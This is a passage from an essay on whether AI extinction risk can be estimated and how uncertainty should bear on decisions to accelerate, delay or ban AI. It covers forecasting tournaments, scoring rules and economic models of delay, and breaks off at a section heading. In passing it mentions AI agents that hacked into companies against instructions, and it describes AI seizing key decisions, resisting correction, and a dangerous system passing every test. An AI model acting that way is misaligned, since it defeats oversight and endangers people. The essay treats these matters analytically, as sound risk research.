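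Even plentiful records may not include events large enough to support an estimate of extinction risk. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, which follow a regular pattern in which deadlier attacks are rarer. Extending the pattern to everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will wipe out humanity in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the pattern covers attacks that differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and reaching the whole human race means extending it by a further factor of ten million. If the pattern changed only slightly over that range, the chance could be a thousand times lower.

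A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and none large enough to end civilisation. But they understand how the energy of an impact relates to its frequency, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. They are extrapolating too, but physics gives them a reason to think the relationship between energy and frequency also holds for larger impacts.

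AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption, if correct, helps predict when such AI could arrive, but not whether people would lose control of it. Each of the six inputs to Carlsmith's calculation is a judgement, so the calculation is not a deduction from theory.

The remaining option is to trust a forecaster's judgement without seeing the reasoning, as people trust an experienced doctor. That makes sense if the forecaster has often been right about similar questions.

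### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no track record could reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know the true probabilities, and F always reports them. G does too, except that he never goes below 1 percent, so he reports 1 percent for an event whose real chance is one in a million.

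Suppose a forecasting site uses logarithmic scoring, in which a forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score below 0. When the one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, F scores almost exactly 0 and G scores −0.01. But either forecaster scores −0.69 on any question with a 50 percent chance, and on an event they gave 20 percent, they score −1.6 if it happens and −0.2 if it doesn't. Luck on ordinary questions can therefore change their scores by much more than 0.01, which hides G's error.

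G's rule changes his answers on only 1 percent of questions and worsens his score on those by around a hundredth of a point, so his average score is worse by roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or a ten-thousandth of a point. The effect of luck on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take on the order of 10,000², or a hundred million, forecasts before F had a 95 percent chance of the better score. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

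Much of this number comes from giving F and G different questions. If both answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events below 1 percent, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If the organisers asked only about such rare events, about 1,000 would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in saying that nobody could ever detect this kind of exaggeration.

Their conclusion about AI still holds, because a forecaster who passed a test of 1,000 questions about floods and bank failures would have shown skill at forecasting those events, not AI extinction. *Is it so much to ask* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast the near future well can also forecast the distant future.

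Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules push forecasters towards high numbers. Under logarithmic scoring, someone who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They say an unsure forecaster does better to choose the upper end of her range, though they accept in a footnote that, strictly, she does best to report the average. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million, she should report about 0.5 percent. She would need the same figure to decide how much insurance is worth buying, even though it may look inflated.

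### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to collect such forecasts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers with *superforecasters*, people whose short-range forecasts had been unusually accurate. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

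The organisers knew the difficulties. That March, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Participants could not wait until 2100 to collect a prize, and nobody would be alive to collect one for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

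These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Both groups' medians are far below what doomers believe, but the experts' median is high enough to worry most people. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

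Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since they were unlikely to be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

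Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the experts if they had to choose, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. The experts were also an unusual sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

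But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, mostly in politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they also underestimated AI's near-term progress more than other participants did. Neither group has a track record of predicting whether AI will cause human extinction.

Estimates of the risk still differ widely. In a survey that titotal describes, AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years at anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology quotes a 2023 study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent and a group of worried people put it at 25 percent. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) finds "astonishingly little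 agreement" about the risk.

### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2 percent. The researchers then asked again, this time giving examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asking people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

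titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever number one has just seen or has in mind. People who answer in percentages usually think of numbers from 1 to 99. People who have just read about lightning think of very long odds. The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the result can't show which mattered more, and experts who had thought about the question for years may be harder to influence. But nobody can use the public's 2 percent as evidence that AI is dangerous, or its 1 in 30 million as evidence that AI is safe.

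Harms's warning about cautious-sounding numbers also applies to whole estimates. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he answers 5 percent. That is about 700 times the best scientific estimate, which is about 1 in 14,000. People who put the chance of AI extinction at 5 percent because a lower number would sound overconfident may be making the same mistake.

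Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI may or may not be too high. Geologists know how often Yellowstone erupts, so titotal can tell that Ed's estimate is too high. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI, so the example shows how someone could overestimate the risk, but not that anyone has.

### Low numbers have the same problem

The objection that nobody can justify a 10 percent probability of extinction applies equally to 0.01 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes write as though it applied only to high figures. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own limit for techno-optimism near 0.015 percent. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase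 existential risk. That claim compares the risk with restrictions to the risk without them, so it requires some idea of both.

They defend this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a respectable principle of liberal government, and it may be a good reason to leave a harmless-looking technology alone. But the principle is about who has to justify a law, and it can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is. Someone who builds a dangerous machine also imposes a risk on neighbours who never agreed to it, and those neighbours could ask the builder for a justification too.

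The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks how people would react to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. There would be no reference class and no theory of alien behaviour, but it would be odd to conclude from this that governments needn't prepare.

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the tournament paper and later worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends explicit probabilities because the alternative is vague words. Twenty-three NATO officers gave widely different answers when asked what phrases like "probably" and "little chance" meant to them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk is "negligible". Hickman asks what range they have in mind.

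Hickman gives an example of two people who disagree about AI. One, a sceptic, puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1 percent. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of an attack followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction already gives 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if she had written that the sceptic thought extinction "very unlikely" and would become "more concerned".

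Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes. On December 15, 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They gave 45 percent by late January and 70 percent on February 11, when some commentators still said there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. These forecasts were impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute that forecasting works for wars. Wars are common enough to have reference classes, and this question had an answer within three months. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, such as AI's economic effects.

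Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, gives a better reply in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He points out that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. A minister who blocks a safety law because the danger seems far-fetched has made a forecast. Writing it as a number lets other people see it and object, though it doesn't make the forecast any better founded.

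Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure like 10 percent carries no authority by itself, and that officials shouldn't multiply it by eight billion lives as if it were a measurement. But that doesn't mean they should act as if the figure were zero.

### Belief, plausibility and probability

Lohn thinks part of the problem is asking for a single number when the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance. He asks readers to imagine that they have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and to estimate how likely the next roll is to show a star.

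A cautious answer is 1/6, because only one face definitely has a star. Lohn calls this *belief*, the strength of the evidence in favour. Another answer is 4/6, because only two faces definitely don't have a star. He calls this *plausibility*, what remains after subtracting the evidence against. The usual estimate of *probability* is 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star and the hidden ones may be similar. The theory behind these terms dates from the 1970s.

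Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to 1, namely their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance (I). For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then:

- belief = C
- plausibility = C + I
- probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Two people who both say there is a 25 percent chance of catastrophe may mean quite different things:

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
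|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

Someone with the numbers in the top row is like a gambler who has examined every face of a four-sided die and found one star. She puts the chance of rolling a star at 25 percent, and only the roll is uncertain. Someone with the numbers in the bottom row is like a gambler with a thousand-sided die who has seen only four faces, one with a star and three blank. He also says 25 percent, but seeing four more faces could raise his estimate to 5 in 8 or lower it to 1 in 8.

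This difference affects what a government should do. If its advisers are like the woman with the four-sided die, more research into the size of the risk is a waste of money, and the government should either reduce the risk or accept it. If they are like the man with the thousand-sided die, it should fund that research and avoid decisions it couldn't reverse after seeing the results.

The method also changes what happens when two experts agree. Suppose, in Lohn's example, that one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain, and that they have independent evidence. If the rest is ignorance for both, they have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, and their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. But if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the standard rule for combining them gives only about 4 percent, since each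 expert now has strong evidence for safety. Anyone who had merely heard "15 percent" and "20 percent" couldn't tell which calculation to do. (AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so treating them as independent would usually be wrong. Lohn recommends something closer to averaging in such cases.)

The formula for probability is the weakest part because it assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. If the man with the thousand-sided die instead treated each hidden face as equally likely to have a star or be blank, he would say 49.9 percent, not 25. Evidence about AI also isn't a random sample, because researchers look for particular kinds of behaviour. Lohn concedes that his three numbers are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

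When people know very little, almost anything is highly plausible, including that AI will kill everyone and that a ban on AI will prevent the cure for a plague that kills everyone. Lohn expects that large plausibility figures might push governments towards more aggressive action, but governments would also need to work out the plausible harm from that action.

### An accelerationist claim

Lohn's method is just as useful for claims that AI is safe. In Lohn's terms, Andreessen's "category error" means that he sees no evidence for catastrophe, so C is 0. His probability of catastrophe is then zero, however little he knows. It is zero for [0, 1, 0] and also for [0, 0.05, 0.95], where the plausibility of catastrophe is 95 percent. The second case is like looking at one face of a twenty-sided die, finding it blank, and concluding that the die has no stars.

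The earlier machines that Andreessen relies on, such as toasters, are blank faces, but most of the hidden faces concern machines that make their own plans, and earlier machines provide little evidence about those. A small amount of evidence on the other side, such as the AI agents that hacked into companies against instructions, would also raise C slightly above 0. With the invented numbers [0.001, 0.05, 0.949], the probability is about 2 percent and the plausibility is still 95 percent.

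Andreessen's claim that AI *can't* kill everyone requires N to be 1, which leaves no room for ignorance. MIRI's claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone similarly requires C to be close to 1, if it means that the evidence shows this. Someone who only wants AI to be developed quickly could hold a much weaker view. She might think there is an 80 percent chance that faster AI would save more lives than it took, while admitting that her numbers were [0.08, 0.02, 0.9]. That would be a sensible basis for speeding up AI tools that screen for cancer, but a poor one for doing anything irreversible.

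### Predicting what nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some of this ignorance was unavoidable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The second step is a matter of logic, because anyone who could say today what physicists will discover in 2040, and show that it was true, would already have made the discovery.

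The physicist David Deutsch extends this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by distinguishing prediction, which follows from good explanations that people already have, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. The astronomer Martin Rees had given civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Deutsch replied that the odds in Russian roulette can be calculated because everyone knows how many chambers the gun has. He argued that civilisation's survival depends instead on ideas that people have yet to think of, so nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone give them odds.

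Extinction by AI fits this description because it depends on whether researchers discover how to align a superintelligence, and no one can say now what they will discover.

However, people can sometimes predict how often discoveries will happen without predicting what they will be. A drug company doesn't know which of its new compounds will work, but it can plan around the fact that only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. It knows this rate because thousands of drugs have been through trials. No such record exists for a discovery that people need to make only once, so Popper's argument is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Popper's argument is also weaker for short-term forecasts. Someone forecasting the next two years, unlike someone forecasting the year 2100, can assume that most of the relevant ideas already exist.

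The argument weakens some doomer claims more than others. Popper allowed predictions of what would happen under stated conditions, and Yudkowsky and Soares make one when they say that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. That claim could be false, but it concerns methods that already exist. The argument more seriously weakens MIRI's figure of over 90 percent if governments do nothing, which also depends on researchers not finding better methods in time, and the suggestion that alignment could take generations.

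Popper's argument counts more heavily against accelerationists, because he was attacking people who believed in laws of historical destiny, Marx in particular, and the philosophical accelerationists believe in something very similar. Land thinks that capitalism must escape human control, and Verdon thinks that the future will be better "statistically" because of physics. Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns forecasts how knowledge will grow, which Popper said nobody could do. Andreessen quotes Deutsch in support of optimism, but Deutsch claims only that people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow them to solve, given the right knowledge, not that they will find that knowledge in time to survive.

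Deutsch does give accelerationists one good argument. Nobody can foresee every danger, so a society that stops creating knowledge will have no defence when an unexpected one arrives, such as a new disease. This counts against a ban on AI that lasts for generations, unless other research could supply the same knowledge. But the argument holds only if people survive their mistakes long enough to learn from them. Popper assumed the same when he advised governments to prefer small changes, watch for unwanted results and correct them. MIRI says this assumption fails for superintelligence.

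## How sure one must be to speed up, slow down or stop

Governments and AI companies have to decide how fast to go even if nobody can say how likely a disaster is. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks this uncertainty is a reason to go ahead. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world, and says nobody can foresee what AI will do either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. (He still supports alignment research and has funded some.)

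Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticizes the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead. Anyone could list a hundred such possibilities, only one of which is that they kill all humans, but that wouldn't make the chance of it 1 percent. Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent, so he too expects people to survive. He objects that Cowen calls the danger "distant" without saying how distant or how he knows.

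Alexander would give 50 percent to any statement he knew nothing about, but, as with splitting the future into "good" and "bad", the result depends on how he divides up the question. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether AI that can do all valuable work will arrive (p₁), whether it will take over the main decisions (p₂), whether its goals will be wrong from the start (p₃) and, if not, whether they will go wrong later and resist correction (p₄). Then:

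p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone with no idea about any of the four could put each at 50 percent, which gives a p(doom) of 19 percent instead of 50. Alexander is right that not knowing is no reason to expect safety, but it also doesn't justify any particular estimate of the danger.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* objects that Cowen uses ignorance about the long run to dismiss warnings about the short run. Engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down, even if they can't predict the long-term effects of nuclear power. The objection is fair, though engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands neural networks.

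Cowen has a better argument in a passage Alexander doesn't quote. He imagines someone asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land, and replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. Most Americans have known only US dominance and slow technological change, and he thinks that calm is ending with or without AI. He argues that if upheaval is coming anyway, people should at least get something in return.

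Cowen is right that a world without advanced AI would not be safe. But upheaval can come faster or slower, and the end of a calm period doesn't show which is better. To argue for speed, he also has to claim that AI will help with other existential risks, that it will prolong American dominance, that waiting would favour China and that no international agreement is possible. His case therefore depends on predictions about the medium term, which he says nobody can predict well, and not on his agnosticism.

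### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Counting lives is a simple way to find out how much a delay must achieve. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. The United Nations puts the world's population at about 8.3 billion. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives, and extinction would cost 8.3 billion, so the delay breaks even when

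cut in extinction risk = 62 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.75 percentage points

If the extra year lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, it would save 83 million lives on average and cost 62 million. If it lowered the risk only to 9.5 percent, it would save about 42 million, and going ahead would be better. Andreessen's claim that delay kills takes account of only one side of this sum. (Strictly, the break-even figure is a little lower when the risk is high, because the AI would have killed some of the people who die during the delay.)

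Assuming that AI would end all death is very generous to accelerationists. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, because many people still died of old age or couldn't get the treatments, a year's delay would mean 6.2 million more deaths, and the threshold would fall to 0.075 points.

Counting years of life instead of lives can also lower the threshold. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases without stopping ageing, they might gain 15 years each, whereas the average person alive has about 40 years left. The threshold would then be (62 million × 15) ÷ (8.3 billion × 40), or 0.28 percentage points. But if AI could make old people young again, an 85-year-old would lose as many years by dying too soon as a child would, and the threshold would return to 0.75 points.

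Counting future generations makes a larger difference. Bostrom distinguishes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only people who already exist, from an *impersonal* view, which also counts those who might exist later. On the impersonal view, if extinction would prevent another 100 billion lives, the threshold falls to about 0.06 points, and it approaches zero if the future is long enough.

The number of possible future people isn't enough to justify delay if superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching AI. If other causes have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and AI would remove that risk, then each year of delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people there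 might be. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

All these thresholds assume that delay makes AI safer. Delay might instead raise the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a delay has a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk by 2 points and a 30 percent chance of raising it by 3. On average it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which is more than enough to justify the delay if AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, but not enough if it would prevent all of them.

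A person's p(doom) therefore doesn't determine whether she should want a delay. Imagine a pessimist who puts the risk at 60 percent but thinks alignment will take generations, so one more year would cut the risk by only 0.1 points. An optimist puts it at 3 percent and thinks a year of testing would halve it. On the basic calculation, the optimist should want the delay and the pessimist shouldn't, though she might want a permanent ban. A very low p(doom) can still rule out a delay, because no delay can take 0.75 points off a risk of 0.5 percent. Above 0.75 percent, the choice depends on how much the person thinks the delay would reduce the risk.

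### Growth against extinction

Economists have built models that also count the value of being richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) imagines a planner who chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone.

Jones first assumes *log utility*, under which doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich the person is. According to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of a talk by Jones, the planner under this assumption runs the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and there is a one in three chance that everybody dies. That corresponds to growth of about 10 percent a year and an extinction risk of about 1 percent a year.

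The planner stops when the value of life, measured in units of consumption, equals growth divided by risk, which here is 10 ÷ 1 = 10. The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra goods matter less to them. For the planner to stop after 40 years, that value must start at about 6. If the risk were 2 percent a year, growth divided by risk would be only 5, which is below the starting value, so the planner would never switch the AI on. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports the same result. To support speed with this model, one must therefore know that the yearly risk is below about 1.7 percent (10 ÷ 6), and nobody can measure it that precisely.

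Growiec and Prettner ask a slightly different question. In one of their scenarios, a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately, and an aligned one makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year, compared with 1.75 percent without it. (Houlden's 2024 summary of *The AI Dilemma* mentions a tentative estimate that growth above 30 percent has a 30 percent chance of lasting a decade this century.) With future well-being discounted at 3 percent a year, the highest risk worth taking depends on *risk aversion*, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

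| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 (log utility) | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(Growiec and Prettner's text gives 0.0028 percent for the third row, but their table and formulas give 0.28 percent.)

Tolerance for extinction risk falls sharply above 1 because well-being then has an upper limit. Someone already near that limit would gain almost nothing from becoming a thousand times richer, and would lose everything by dying. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of people's behavior find them. They admit it isn't obvious whether one can infer from such studies how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

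Their lowest figures also depend on how close people already are to the ceiling. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times what a person needs to stay alive, which would mean that someone living on $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If the multiple were 50 instead, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula, with a risk aversion of 1.5, would be about 9 percent, not 0.28 percent. So the model doesn't establish that only a tiny risk is acceptable.

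They mainly recommend spending much more on AI safety, and this doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even a planner who would accept a 45 percent risk in exchange for fast growth would pay a lot to reduce it. But they warn that a few political leaders and executives, who seem unusually willing to gamble, will probably make the decision.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The scenarios in the table treat AI as a source of wealth. In Jones's model, the planner accepts much more danger if AI also helps people live longer, and Bostrom makes longer lives the centre of his argument. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they could stay as healthy as 20-year-olds, who would live about 1,400 years if their risk of dying never rose. If launching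 it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months for a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years for 50 percent. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. With no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and launching immediately is best in his model even at a 95 percent risk. But in that no-progress case, discounting future years of life at 3 percent makes never launching the best choice for any starting risk of 50 percent or more in his table.

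Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short delay, so his case for keeping delays short is weaker than his figures suggest. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies every year. By his own count of daily deaths, the real figure is about 0.75 percent, because most people alive are still fairly young. Using 0.75 percent in his formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, since people become more likely to die as they age.

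Bostrom advises developing the most capable systems quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using them widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because he expects researchers to learn most from the finished system. He thinks the length of the pause should depend on test results. In his model, a system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80 percent of the time, whereas MIRI expects a dangerous superintelligence to pass every test.

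Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. In a LessWrong discussion of his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote it to suggest that acceleration is desirable. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He had shown in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be best if it lowers existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent".

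The paper also shows that old and young people have conflicting interests. An 85-year-old may have no other chance of living much longer and could sensibly accept a high risk, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer system. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor have less to lose. But an accident would also kill healthy people who wanted to wait.

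### Precaution and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting without an agreed probability. Under the version that governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is easy to accept because it only rules out waiting for proof. The stronger version, which Andreessen blames for the slow growth of nuclear power, requires evidence of safety first, so it would forbid building superintelligence today.

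Cowen, like Narayanan and Kapoor, puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. According to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

A burden of proof determines who wins when neither side can prove its case. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution because most people think punishing the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty. To assign it for AI, we would first have to judge whether building a fatal system is worse than giving up a beneficial one, and how likely each mistake is, so a burden of proof can't replace that judgement.

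The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to wait if waiting teaches people something. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 if it goes well, −1,000 if it kills everyone and 0 if nobody builds it, and the chance that it is fatal is 5 percent. Building it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is better than never building it. But suppose a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the system was fatal, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 98. People could then build the system only if it was safe, so waiting would be worth 0.95 × 98, or about 93.

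The extra value comes from keeping the option not to build. Even if the tests caught only half of fatal systems, waiting would be worth about 68. If they revealed nothing, waiting would be worth 43, slightly less than building now.

If tests can't reveal the danger, as MIRI suspects, and no other progress happens during a short pause, the pause is useless. The choice is then between building the system and banning it. With these payoffs, a 5 percent risk would favour building and a 90 percent risk would favour a ban. People who expect tests to work, however, have a reason to pause even if they think disaster is unlikely.

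Waiting isn't fully reversible either. People who die during a delay can't be brought back, and Bostrom fears that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He also warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends, or that the work might move to secret military programmes. Anyone proposing a pause has to explain how it would avoid these risks, though the risks alone don't show that pausing is a mistake.

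### Tiny chances of vast losses

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every choice, because restrictions can also cause disasters. Putting a number on a vast loss creates the same difficulty. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives. A one in a trillion chance of causing it would then count as much as 10,000 deaths, enough to justify banning a medicine that saved 9,000 people. But the ban also has some minute chance of causing extinction, because one of those people might have gone on to stop a pandemic. Nobody can tell which chance is larger. In a related case that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging", a stranger gets your wallet by promising a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money.

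One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but the limit would be arbitrary, and a government that ignored a thousand separate risks just below it could be ignoring a serious combined danger. Another response is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter, as Growiec and Prettner's higher values of risk aversion do for wealth. This prevents a promise of unlimited riches from outweighing everything else, but someone still has to decide how high the ceiling should be.

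The objection defeats an argument that relies on a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, but not the usual case for caution, because even the superforecasters' median estimate was billions of times higher. People already spend a lot to avoid risks smaller than that estimate. The case for a particular law depends on how much it would reduce the risk. The reduction might be only one in a million, but that would still save 8,300 lives on average among people now alive, without counting anyone in the distant future.

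### What each policy requires

The charge that both camps need confident beliefs is mostly right about their extreme proposals. Someone who opposes every restraint has to reject even the mildest, such as delaying a launch by a week for outside testing. That delay would lead to at most a week's worth of deaths that AI could have prevented, and it would make up for them if it cut the risk of extinction by about one in 7,000. To oppose the delay because of those deaths, one would have to be confident that testing would reduce the risk by less than that. The programme of someone like Andreessen, who says AI can't kill everyone, therefore depends on his confidence.

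A long moratorium is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction enough to outweigh the deaths AI would have prevented in the meantime. At the present death rate, about 1.9 billion people, or 22 percent of those now alive, would die during a 30-year ban. If AI would have prevented all of these deaths, the ban would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 22 percentage points, which is impossible for anyone whose p(doom) is 10 percent. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of them, a cut of about 2 points would be enough. Counting future generations makes the required cut smaller still, so people who care a lot about them can support a ban while being much less sure of doom. But they still have to believe that the ban would lower the risk, because a ban that raised it would harm future generations most of all.

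Between these extremes, people can act on much weaker beliefs. The lives-saved thresholds in the table count only people now alive.

| Policy | What a supporter must believe | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint: no rules aimed at catastrophic risk | AI can't cause a catastrophe, or no available rule would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost | Nearly certain, because a single cheap measure that works would prove her wrong |
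| Selective restraint: outside testing, better security, DNA screening, limits on a few dangerous systems | Some of the dangers are real, and officials can find cheap measures that reduce them | Not very sure; a risk well below 1 percent can be enough |
| Slowdown: a year or two, covering the leading developers | Each extra year would cut the risk by more than 0.75 points if AI would prevent all deaths, or 0.075 if it would prevent a tenth, even after allowing for rivals who don't slow down | Right on average; she needn't think doom is likely |
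| Moratorium: a worldwide ban lasting decades | The risk is high, milder measures would leave most of it in place, governments can enforce a ban, and the time gained would make AI much safer | Fairly sure of all four together, though less sure of a high risk if she counts future generations |

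## What predictions and events so far show

How sure anyone should be about AI depends partly on how well people with similar views have predicted it so far. Doomers, accelerationists and sceptics have all made forecasts whose dates have passed, and the events of 2026 tested several more of their claims.

### Forecasts that have come due

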